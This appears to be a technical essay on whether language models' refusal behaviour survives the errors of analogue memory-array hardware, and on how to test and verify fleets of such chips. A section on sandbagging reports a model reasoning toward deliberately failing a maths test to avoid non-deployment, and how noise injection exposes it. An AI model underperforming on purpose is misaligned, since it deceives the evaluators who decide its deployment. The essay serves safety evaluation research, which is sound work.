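A designer could combine all these methods. Checksums would catch large faults in single columns as they happen, test inputs would find smaller, lasting ones, and a reference column or digital checksum would reveal a fade. All of them would still miss the errors an array makes in normal operation, because engineers set the thresholds above those errors.

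Ordinary errors can ruin a model, as noise did to Qwen3 0.6B in Wu and colleagues' simulations. On an array that noisy, checksum mismatches would stay within their usual range, and test inputs would keep giving the outputs recorded after programming. No cell would be faulty by the hardware's standards, so the checks would report nothing. The damage would appear only in the model's answers, and the people running it would have to test those to find it.

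## Whether refusal and other safety behaviour survive the errors

Most studies of language models on noisy arrays measure accuracy and don't test how the models respond to harmful requests. Büchel and colleagues did, and their results are the closest thing to a safety test of this hardware, although they used simulated arrays of phase-change memory (PCM).

### Refusal on simulated phase-change memory

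They used XSTest, a set of 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" They ran each noisy model on the full set ten times, drawing new noise each time, which amounts to testing ten chips. The figures after ± give the spread between draws.

| Model | Condition | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | no noise | 82.0% | 18.4% |
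| Phi-3-mini, original | PCM noise | 73.3% ± 6.7 | 11.4% ± 4.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, retrained | no noise | 81.5% | 16.0% |
| Phi-3-mini, retrained | PCM noise | 80.7% ± 2.5 | 16.5% ± 3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | no noise | 77.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | PCM noise | 79.1% ± 8.7 | 11.4% ± 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, retrained | no noise | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, retrained | PCM noise | 87.5% ± 2.4 | 16.7% ± 4.3 |

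Phi-3-mini refused 164 of the 200 harmful prompts without noise and about 147 with it. If the spread is a standard deviation, the average of ten draws is uncertain by about two points, so the drop of 8.7 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama 3.2 1B refused slightly more prompts of both kinds with noise.

Noise hardly changed the models that Büchel and colleagues had retrained to tolerate it. For Llama, the retraining affected refusal more than the noise did. Before any noise was added, the retrained model refused 41 harmless prompts, compared with 20 for the original.

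### A higher threshold for refusing

Noise made Phi-3-mini refuse less often, but did it also make the model worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones? A simple model of refusal can separate the two. Suppose the language model gives every prompt a harm score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts form two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves is

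d = z(share of harmful prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused),

where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p below it. Without noise, Phi-3-mini's distance is 0.92 − (−0.90) = 1.82. With noise it is 0.62 − (−1.20) = 1.82 again. The noisy model told the two kinds of prompt apart as well as before, but its threshold had risen by about 0.3 standard deviations. For Llama 3.2 1B, the distance fell slightly, from 2.14 to 2.01.

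With noise, Phi-3-mini refused 11% fewer harmful prompts and 38% fewer harmless ones. This fits a raised threshold for refusing better than it fits broken text, which could also lower refusal rates because a model that writes nonsense isn't refusing. If noise had turned a fixed share of answers into nonsense, both rates would have fallen in the same proportion.

A developer could probably correct a raised threshold with a little more safety training, but a model that could no longer recognise harmful requests would need much more. However, the calculation uses averages over ten draws and a test of plain questions, XSTest, which doesn't include jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into complying).

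### Stronger noise and other kinds of error

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tested a wider range of errors on ordinary digital hardware. They added random noise to Llama-3-8B's weights or activations, or rounded its numbers to 4 bits. They then sent it requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and scored the replies in three ways. HarmBench's classifier judges whether a reply does what the request asked. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judges whether the reply is unsafe. The third method only checks whether the reply begins with a refusal phrase.

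| Error | Average on 11 ability tests | Harmful by HarmBench's classifier | Unsafe by Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, 5% | 65.0% | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Activation noise, 10% | 56.9% | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
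| Activation noise, 12% | 51.8% | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |
| Weights in 4 bits | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Weights and activations in 4 bits | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |

The weight-noise levels are hard to compare with the noise in a real array, because Liu and colleagues call the noise absolute but give no unit. Typical weights in such a model are around 0.01, so noise with a standard deviation of 1 would destroy it, and thousandths are a more plausible unit. The loss of ability is a better basis for comparison. At level 2, Llama-3-8B lost 7.8 points on its ability tests, close to the 8.0 that Phi-3-mini lost under simulated PCM noise.

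Activation noise has a clearer scale, since Liu and colleagues express it as a share of the activations' standard deviation. If a typical weight is 0.1 and the largest is 0.4, cell noise of 2% of the largest weight is 0.008, or 8% of a typical weight. If the signs are random, the error in each output is then about 8% of a typical output. Activation noise of 5% to 12% therefore covers roughly what a noisy RRAM array might cause. The match is loose, because Liu and colleagues add noise to the vectors that pass through the model, while an array adds error to the result of every matrix multiplication.

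They also tried to repair the damage with a hundred more steps of safety training on 800 examples. This cut the share of unsafe replies at weight-noise level 2 from 22.3% to 10.7%, as measured by Llama Guard, and lowered the model's ability score without noise by 1.2 points. They then ran ten steps of a different method, which shifts the weights of a few layers in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compares the losses, and moves the weights towards the side with the lower loss. This method should favour weights that tolerate noise, but at weight-noise level 2 it changed the three harm scores by only about a point each, and not all in the right direction. Nearly all the gain came from the ordinary safety training, which moved the model further from complying with harmful requests before any noise was added.

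### A failure to refuse may still be harmless

At the highest level of activation noise, more than half the replies no longer began with a refusal. Yet HarmBench's classifier labelled slightly fewer replies harmful than at the next level down, because the noise had also damaged the model's ability to write harmful answers.

Liu and colleagues also tested an extreme case, Qwen2-7B with its weights and activations in 4 bits. Its perplexity rose from 7.6 to more than 3,200, so it was writing nonsense. None of its replies began with a refusal, which would count as a complete failure of safety. But HarmBench's classifier labelled none of the replies harmful, and Llama Guard labelled 72% of them unsafe. A safety score for a badly damaged model is therefore of little use unless someone also checks whether the replies make sense.

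Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, sorted the replies in more detail. Their models reuse one block of layers several times for each token. They added noise once, to the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, instead of to the weights. With noise twice as large as the state, a 1.4-billion-weight model called Ouro still wrote fluent text but refused 25% of safety-related requests instead of 73%. Of the 73 replies that were no longer refusals, 12 followed the harmful request, 24 answered a harmless misreading of it with one word swapped, and 25 began to reason but never answered. With noise four times as large as the state, the text was broken or unrelated to the prompt.

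The worrying errors are those large enough to remove refusals but too small to ruin the answers. For example, in Liu and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B with activation noise of about 10%, a quarter of the replies were harmful, but the model still scored 56.9% on its ability tests.

An unchanged refusal rate can also hide both lost and new refusals. Huginn, another of the looped models, lost 14 of its 90 refusals under heavy noise and gained 15 new ones on other answers, so its refusal rate stayed at 7%. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only the prompts that a model refused before the change and answers after it. By that count, up to 16% of Huginn's original refusals would have become answers.

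Even that count needs a baseline, since whether a model refuses a prompt often varies between runs without any hardware error. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, each with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Between 18% and 28% of the prompts drew a refusal in some runs and an answer in others. A tester who compares one reply from a GPU with one from an array could easily mistake this variation for the effect of hardware errors.

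### Does refusal fail before ability?

If noise removed refusals long before it damaged anything else, an array could pass every accuracy test and still be unsafe. The table compares the loss of refusals with the loss of accuracy in the same experiments, each as a share of the original score. For Liu and colleagues' models, a reply counts as a refusal if it begins with a refusal phrase.

| Model and error | Change in average test score | Change in refusals of harmful prompts |
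|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, PCM noise | −11% | −11% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, PCM noise | −22% | +3% |
| Llama-3-8B, weight noise, level 2 | −12% | −17% |
| Qwen2-7B, weight noise, level 2 | −13% | −10% |
| Llama-3-8B, activation noise, 10% | −16% | −21% |
| Llama-3-8B, weights in 4 bits | −4% | −11% |
| Qwen2-7B, weights in 4 bits | −3% | 0% |

Under random noise, refusal and ability mostly fell together. The same result can look very different depending on how it is reported. At weight-noise level 2, Llama-3-8B's failures to refuse more than doubled, but it still gave 83% of its original refusals.

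The choice of ability test matters just as much. Under PCM noise, Phi-3-mini lost 27% of its score on written maths problems, far more than it lost in refusals, but only 2% on easy science questions. Refusing probably takes far fewer steps than writing out a solution. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites evidence that models decide whether to refuse in the first few tokens of a reply, which makes refusing more like answering a multiple-choice question than doing a long calculation. A small disturbance can flip that decision when the prompt is near the threshold, but a clearly harmful prompt needs a large one.

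This may explain a result that seems to conflict with the table. Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz reported in May 2025 that noise in the activations raised harmful output by up to 27% while step-by-step reasoning stayed largely intact. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, activation noise lowered ability and refusal together. These results can both be true if the reasoning problems in the May 2025 study left more room for error. The studies also used different models and added noise in different places, so we can't tell from these two studies which difference explains the gap.

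The size of the disturbance also affects whether safety or ability declines first. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) moved the weights of LLaMA2-7B-chat by increasing amounts in a random direction. Safety stayed at its original level for small moves and then dropped sharply, while scores on three knowledge tests changed gradually throughout. Small disturbances would therefore reduce that model's ability before its safety, but larger ones would reduce its safety more. Liu and colleagues found no such safe region in their models at the noise levels they tried. On Llama-3-8B, even the lowest level raised all three harm scores by 3 to 4 points.

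*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar region of safety in Qwen2.5-7B. With a little weight noise, the model worded its replies differently but kept their intent. This was a case study of example replies, so it can't show how often noise would change the intent.

### Why random errors do less harm than they could

Random errors in the weights rarely point in the direction that would do the most damage. If n weights each receive independent noise of standard deviation s, the total change has a length of about s·√n, but its component along any one chosen direction is only about s. For a model with 8 billion weights, √n is about 90,000, so if some direction in weight space leads directly to compliance with harmful requests, the noise's component along it is about 1/90,000 of the noise's total length. By contrast, fine-tuning on harmful examples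 systematically moves the weights along such a direction.

*AsFT* (2025), a study of fine-tuning, reports that the region of weights where a model stays safe is wide along the direction from the unaligned to the aligned model and narrow along harmful directions. Random noise can damage refusal, because small errors in all the weights add up in the activations, but it damages the model's other abilities in the same way. An attacker who causes hardware faults deliberately could aim for the narrow directions, so tests with random errors are weak evidence about that case.

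Rounding isn't random in this sense, and its effects on safety are less predictable. Rounding Llama-3-8B's weights to 4 bits reduced its ability about as much as weight noise at level 1 did, but its harmful replies, as judged by HarmBench's classifier, rose by 10 points instead of 4. Qwen2-7B became no less safe. An audit cited in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* found that some rounding methods changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while one popular 4-bit format never changed them by more than 3. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can also make a model refuse more.

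Of the errors an analogue array makes, converter rounding is probably the one whose effect on refusal is hardest to predict from a model's score on ability tests.

Perplexity is an especially poor guide to whether safety behaviour survives. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites findings that rounding can remove trained safeguards while perplexity stays low. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, rounding the weights raised perplexity only from 8.3 to 9.0, and weight noise at level 2 raised it to 20.8. But HarmBench's classifier found more harmful replies after rounding. Several of the array studies score their models mainly by perplexity.

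Errors could also affect trained behaviour other than refusal. Developers sometimes remove dangerous knowledge from a model through a method called unlearning, and the same 2025 study cites a case in which rounding brought back up to 83% of what a model had supposedly unlearned. Noise can also undo sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) uses noise to expose abilities that a model hides. This is useful to evaluators, but it also means a model could show an ability on a noisy array that it had not shown in tests on a GPU.

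### Where a model stores refusal

If a few matrices held most of a model's refusal behaviour, a designer could protect those and leave the rest on noisy arrays. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for such matrices in two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Each pair had a safety-trained model and a matching base model without that training. They copied some of the safety-trained model's weights into the base model and counted how many harmful prompts it then refused. They used only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered, so copying all the weights would make the base model refuse every prompt.

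On 100 such prompts for one pair, copying all the feed-forward weights restored 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights restored 8. The remaining 31 must depend on the two kinds of weights together, or on the few weights outside both. Copying the feed-forward weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention weights. On smaller sets of 30 prompts, the feed-forward weights restored more refusals than the attention weights for both pairs and on all three tests of harmful prompts.

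Zong and colleagues then copied the feed-forward weights four layers at a time. Layers 8 to 11 did best in most comparisons, and a search for the best combination picked them first in all six trials. But on their own they restored only 13 of the 100 refusals. Copying six of the seven groups restored 64, the best result, and adding the last group lowered this to 61.

This is a problem for analogue designs because the feed-forward weights, which make up two-thirds of the fixed weights in a standard transformer, benefit most from being in an array. The earlier estimate for texts of 2,048 tokens gave a tenfold energy saving if arrays cut the energy used by the fixed matrices 40-fold. The table repeats that calculation for a 32-layer model that keeps some feed-forward weights on digital circuits, where they use as much energy as before.

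| Feed-forward weights kept digital | Overall energy saving |
|---|---|
| None | 10-fold |
| Layers 8 to 11 | 5.7-fold |
| All layers | 1.4-fold |

Keeping four layers digital would give up almost half the saving to protect weights responsible for a minority of the refusals. Protecting all the weights involved in refusal would leave little reason to build the array.

It isn't clear that this would protect the right weights. Zong and colleagues measured which weights carry refusal from one model to another, and the weights most sensitive to noise may be different. When Liu and colleagues disturbed one layer at a time and measured the damage to safety, the most sensitive layers were 24, 12, 31 and 29 in Llama-3-8B and 12, 19 and 11 in Qwen2-7B. When they applied their noise-tolerance training to only a few layers of Llama-3-8B, the choice of layers affected the results for rounding but made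 almost no difference for weight noise. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, found that a model's most vulnerable layer can change after robustness training. If the digital layers were fixed in silicon, they could therefore miss the most vulnerable layer after the model was updated.

Storing several copies of the feed-forward weights and averaging their outputs might work better, because all the weights would stay in arrays. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, this recovered a good part of the lost maths accuracy, but they did not test refusal. Further safety training takes even fewer resources. Liu and colleagues ran a hundred steps in 19 minutes, and similar training could give a model more margin against errors before it is written to a chip.

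### No refusal test on a real RRAM chip

Nobody seems to have published a refusal test on a physical RRAM chip. The main obstacle is the size of the models. The smallest model in the XSTest results above, Llama 3.2 1B, has 1.2 billion weights, so storing it with two cells per weight would take about 800 NeuRRAM chips. About 19 of TetraMem's planned MLX300 chips would be enough.

The closest measurement on analogue hardware used flash memory. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, ran the fixed matrix multiplications of two 8-billion-weight models on a cluster of 16 flash chips and did the rest digitally. Llama-3's maths score on GSM8K fell from 74.8% to 51.2%. Phi-3-mini's score fell by a similar amount, 21 points, under simulated PCM noise, which also reduced its refusals. The flash chips may therefore be noisy enough to change refusal too, but the study reports only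 language-modelling loss and ability tests.

The other model, LLaDA, lost much less, falling from 70.2% to 62.8%. It is a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over many rounds, leaving uncertain words until it has more context. An ordinary model can't change a word once it has written it, so if noise turns the first word of a refusal into the first word of an answer, the rest of the reply is likely to follow. A diffusion model might therefore also keep its refusals better. Testing this on all 450 XSTest prompts would take about 15 minutes at 50 tokens per second and 100 tokens per reply.

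## What a test on one chip says about another

Digital chips of the same type behave alike. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that the same language-model calculations gave identical outputs, down to the last bit, on separate Nvidia cards of one product rented from two cloud companies. So testing a model on one such card in effect tests it on all of them.

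Programming errors make every resistive chip a slightly different model, and drift changes each one over time. Yet evaluators typically send each safety prompt once, as Larsen points out, and normally to a model on digital hardware.

A large language model fills many chips, so the relevant unit is the complete set of arrays that holds it. In the rest of this section, "a copy of the model" means one such set.

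### How much copies differ

Suppose a test uses 200 harmful prompts and the model refuses 80% of them. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points,

so the true rate probably lies between about 74% and 86%. This range allows for luck in the choice of prompts but not for luck in the choice of copy.

The second kind of luck can have a larger effect. When Büchel and colleagues simulated PCM, the refusal rate of the unmodified Phi-3-mini varied between noise draws by 6.7 points. If that is a standard deviation and the rates follow a bell curve, 10 points below the average is 1.5 standard deviations, and about 70 of every 1,000 copies would fall at least that far below it.

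The 7% is rough because ten draws give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The true value could be anywhere from 4.6 to 12.2 points, so the share of such copies could be between 1.5% and 21%. Chance variation on borderline prompts may also account for some of the spread, but for at most 2.8 of the 6.7 points, and removing that much would lower the 7% to 5%. On the other hand, the simulation gives every copy the same noise level, whereas a factory will probably produce some chips with worse cells than others.

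Testing more prompts on the same copy hardly helps, as the table shows for a model that refuses 80% of harmful prompts on average.

| Copies tested | Harmful prompts on each | Total replies | Standard error of the estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 7.3 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6.8 points |
| 10 | 200, different for each copy | 2,000 | 2.3 points |

Noisy copies of a model can differ widely even when their average barely changes. Noise hardly moved Llama 3.2 1B's average refusal rate, but the rate varied by 8.7 points between copies, so about one in eight copies would fall at least 10 points below the average.

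Training both models to tolerate noise cut the spread for each to about 2.5 points. On GSM8K, the school maths test, Phi-3-mini's spread fell from 8.1 points to 1.0. The smaller spread seems to me as good a reason for hardware-aware training as the higher average scores, because a test on one copy of a retrained model is a much better guide to how the other copies will perform.

*Edge AI without Compromise* describes fitting a model to the measured outputs of one NeuRRAM chip. This makes a test on that chip less informative about another, which would need its own retraining and would end up with different intended weights as well as different errors.

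### The same copy a year later

*VeRA+* (2026), a study of ways to correct RRAM drift, uses a formula from IBM's simulation software. In this formula, a cell's conductance shifts by an average of 0.089 · log(t) µS after t seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.042 · log(t) + 0.41 µS. With natural logarithms, the average shift after an hour is 0.73 µS, which agrees with the 0.7 µS that Falcone and colleagues measured. The standard deviation is 0.76 µS after an hour and 1.14 µS after a year. The formula also gives each cell an error of about 5% of its conductance.

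The conductance range of Falcone and colleagues' cells starts at 10 µS, and designs that store each weight in a pair of cells keep many of them there. An hour after writing, a cell at 10 µS has a total random error of about 0.9 µS. If later changes are independent of earlier ones, it moves by about another 0.85 µS by the end of the year. The year-old copy then differs from the copy that passed the test by nearly as much as that copy differed from the intended weights. Cells at high conductance change less in proportion, because the 5% error dominates there.

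Long-term measurements are scarce. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* reports that an image classifier with weights from PCM hardware stayed above 93.5% accuracy for a day with regular recalibration, but its one-year figures are extrapolated. *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* reports results for small language models after a month of drift, and suggests rewriting the same model into the cells more often where a month is too long.

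Rewriting removes the drift but creates a new set of programming errors, so earlier safety tests no longer apply to that copy. If each write has a 7% chance of producing a copy 10 points below average, a machine rewritten weekly can be expected to run such a copy for three or four weeks a year.

### How many clean replies are enough

For the most dangerous requests, such as instructions for building weapons, an operator may want evidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000. If the failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in n independent replies would be 0.999^n, which drops below 5% at about n = 3,000. So 3,000 replies with no failures give 95% confidence that the rate is lower. If one reply fails, the test needs about 4,700 replies in total. At the same confidence, 200 replies with no failures show only that failures are rarer than about 1 in 67.

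At 50 tokens per second, generating 3,000 replies of 100 tokens each takes only 100 minutes. Judging them is harder. If an automatic judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as failures, it will flag about 30 of the 3,000, and someone has to read those. In Larsen's study, two language models acting as judges agreed on only 89% of replies.

The result then holds for one copy, at one age, for prompts like those in the test. To extend it to other copies, the tester has to sample copies the same way they sample replies. If ten sampled copies are all good, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of all copies are bad. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 copies, all good, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

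Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, used a much more pessimistic test, searching for the most damaging combination of cell errors that would still pass write-and-verify. Each cell error was small, but together they raised the tested networks' error rates to nearly 100%. Simulations with 100,000 random draws seemed to have converged, but they gave far lower error rates.

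I don't think this should worry an operator much, because random errors almost never line up in the worst direction. Qin and colleagues accept that such combinations of errors may be exceedingly rare. For practical use they propose a milder measure, the score that only the worst k% of copies fall below, with k = 1 as an example. Ten randomly drawn copies have less than a 10% chance of including one from the worst 1%, so most published simulations of language models can't estimate this score.

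They also warn that methods which raise the average can do surprisingly little for the worst case. Büchel and colleagues' retraining narrowed the spread between copies, but ten draws are too few to show how it affected the worst 1% of copies.

### Faults that average scores miss

Faults in digital hardware can go unnoticed for weeks. For example, in September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why its Claude models had given worse answers for several weeks.

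- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, until a routine change on 29 August made it worse. In the worst hour, it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who had asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
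- Also from 25 August, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. It depended on the batch size and even on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's engineers ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tried changes on small groups of users first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation at first, and the company didn't start investigating until late in the month. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

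The benchmarks had little chance of detecting the routing error at first, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model scores 80% and a fault ruins 0.8% of its replies. The score falls by about 0.6 points. On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.3 points, which is too large to detect that drop. Detecting it reliably by comparing two runs would take around 60,000 questions in each.

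Arrays would make this kind of fault harder to trace. Anthropic fixed its bugs by correcting or withdrawing the code on every affected server, but a bad copy on an array has its own errors, which engineers can't learn about from any other machine. Anthropic also found that its routing was "sticky", meaning that later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. An operator of arrays would have good reason to keep each conversation on one machine, since its saved keys and values are already stored there, so a few users could get most of the bad replies.

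A benchmark of typical questions would also miss errors that occur only on unusual prompts, such as sums that exceed the ADCs' range.

Ordinary variation between runs also hides small faults, and it remains even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. At that setting, 5% to 12% of Larsen's harmful prompts drew different verdicts across five runs, which Larsen attributes partly to GPU arithmetic and partly to inconsistent judging. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single reply matched the overall verdict from 20 replies 92.5% of the time. Two fault-free machines that each gave one reply could therefore disagree on as many as 15% of prompts, which would make it easy to miss a hardware fault that changed 5% of replies.

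Choosing prompts carefully reduces this problem. In Larsen's tests, 89% of the copyright requests drew unstable verdicts, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm did. If a GPU refuses a prompt every time and an array sometimes answers it, the hardware is the likely cause. But a small error is least likely to change the response to such a prompt, so a test also needs borderline prompts, with several replies to each.

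### Abilities that appear only with noise

Noise usually makes a model worse, but it can raise the scores of a model that is sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). Tice and colleagues tested this in three settings. They told some models to answer wrongly, and used others that had been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. In the third, they asked Mistral Large to do its best on maths problems, but let it find a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it scored too well.

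They then added random noise to the weights, with standard deviations from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They repeated the sweep with five random draws and kept the best score. Scores rose in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark in which they had told the model to fail. One model's score on school science questions rose tenfold. Models they had not told to fail rarely gained more than 7%, and never more than 14%.

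Mistral Large solved 66.6% of 30 problems after reading the note, and two noisy versions solved all 30. In its written reasoning, the original argued for giving a wrong answer to stay under the threshold, while the two noisy versions never mentioned the incentive.

The noise that worked is probably similar in size to the noise in an array. In three follow-up experiments, the best levels were 0.0004, 0.0012 and 0.0052. If the largest weight in an array is 0.1, cell noise of 2% is 0.002, which is within this range.

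Any one copy is much less likely to reveal a hidden ability than these results suggest, though, because the reported scores are the best of about 500 noisy versions, and a copy on an array is only one version at one noise level. Only the Mistral case involved a model that nobody had told or trained to underperform, and the developer's note gave that model an obvious reason to. Evaluators could use the method more effectively on a GPU, where they can try hundreds of noise levels, than by waiting for an array to reveal a hidden ability. But a developer who relies on a low score to call a model safe should test the noisy version as well.

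### Replaying a failure

After a harmful reply, investigators want to rerun the same calculation to see what went wrong, and on digital hardware they often can. Cankaya got identical results when the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work between GPUs and batch size (the number of texts processed together) all matched. The exceptions were some models in integer formats, where one piece of software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Of the settings that had to match, only the batch size normally changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per pass.

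Without those records, exact repetition often fails. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different replies, although the model always picked its most probable token. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched the original token for token. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a system that generates tokens at full speed, recomputes them under fixed conditions, and releases them to the user only if the results match.

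Even with complete records, a computation on an analogue array cannot be replayed exactly, because read noise is different at every reading. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report on how countries could check each other's AI computing, lists six obstacles to exact replay, including hardware errors such as those caused by manufacturing defects and cosmic rays. Such errors are rare on a digital chip, but small hardware errors affect every sum on an analogue array.

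Investigators can still estimate how likely the failure was by sending the same prompt to the same copy many times. With 300 tries, they would have a 95% chance of reproducing at least once a failure that happens 1% of the time. They could then run the same test on a GPU. If the failure is just as common there, the hardware didn't cause it. They would have to test the copy before anyone rewrites or recalibrates its arrays, since either would destroy the evidence.

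It also helps to feed the recorded reply to a GPU instead of generating a new one because, as Feng and colleagues point out, one flipped token can change everything after it. Investigators can then look for the first token where the two machines differed.

### Is the stored model the tested one?

Karvonen and colleagues use this kind of replay to test whether a company is running the model it claims to run. Many systems choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and picking the candidate with the highest total. A checker that uses the same random seed gets the same random numbers and makes nearly the same choices.

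Suppose the model scores "cannot" at 5.0 and "can" at 4.6, and the random numbers added to them are 0.1 and 0.3. The totals are 5.1 and 4.9, so the reply should contain "cannot". If it contains "can" instead, the gap is 0.2. One small gap could come from harmless rounding, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with the one from trusted machines.

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines, and the method detected a model with weights rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It became less sensitive when the trusted set included two types of GPU. For one model, ordinary differences between the two types made it hard to detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

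A model's outputs differ far more between an array and a GPU than between two GPUs. In Büchel and colleagues' results, array noise lowered the scores of retrained models about as much as rounding to 4 bits did. So a check lenient enough to pass an array running the right model would probably also pass a cheaper, rounded version, and might pass one that someone had lightly retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. The checker could instead record how each copy behaves just after its weights are written and look for later changes, but this works only if the cells held the right model at the start.

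Cryptography doesn't solve this problem either. *Seal, Then Sample* describes a way to register a model's exact weights and later prove that a reply came from them. For Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, registration took 5.4 hours. Running the model once and producing the proof took 13.9 hours, and checking the proof took 46 seconds on an ordinary processor that didn't hold the weights. The proof covers exact digital arithmetic. For an array, the registered file contains the weights sent to the programming circuits, but the cells hold slightly different values.

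The operator could also read the cells back. If noise is about 8% of a typical weight, as in the earlier example, the readings would easily distinguish unrelated models. They would be much less useful for detecting light retraining, which can change most weights by far less than that.

### Testing a fleet of arrays

Judging the results of thorough tests on every copy at every age would take too long, but an operator could test every copy quickly and some of them thoroughly.

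1. Test the model on GPUs, with and without simulated noise, and collect several replies to each prompt for comparison.
2. Send 200 harmful prompts to every copy after its cells have settled and its chips have reached working temperature. Rewrite any copy that refuses less than 75%. If the average is 80%, this catches a copy whose true rate is 70% about 94% of the time.
3. Choose 59 copies at random and collect 3,000 replies from each to the gravest requests, using new prompts. This takes about 100 machine-hours. Report the worst copy as well as the average.
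4. Repeat the tests after an hour, a day, a month and a year. RRAM drift follows the logarithm of time, so the cells change by roughly similar amounts between these dates.
5. Test a copy again whenever someone rewrites or recalibrates it, and keep sending test prompts to machines in use.

If copies vary as much as those of the unmodified Phi-3-mini, about a quarter would fail the second step, including many that are only slightly below average. The operator would need about a third more writes, which is a small burden, and a retrained model would need fewer. A GPU can also check live replies using fairly little energy. Karvonen and colleagues note that processing a finished text is often three to five times as fast as generating it, because the GPU handles many tokens at once. If the energy falls in proportion, checking one reply in a hundred would add 5% to 8% to the energy use of Chong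 and colleagues' simulated accelerator, instead of the 25% estimated earlier.

Anthropic already does part of this on digital hardware. It runs Claude on three kinds of chip and holds them to what it calls strict equivalence standards. After the 2025 faults, it said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

Companies and governments use capability tests to decide how to handle a model. A rule that requires testing "the model" makes sense when the model is a file that every machine runs in the same way. A rule that covered analogue arrays would also have to specify which hardware to test, how many copies to test, and how long the results remain valid.
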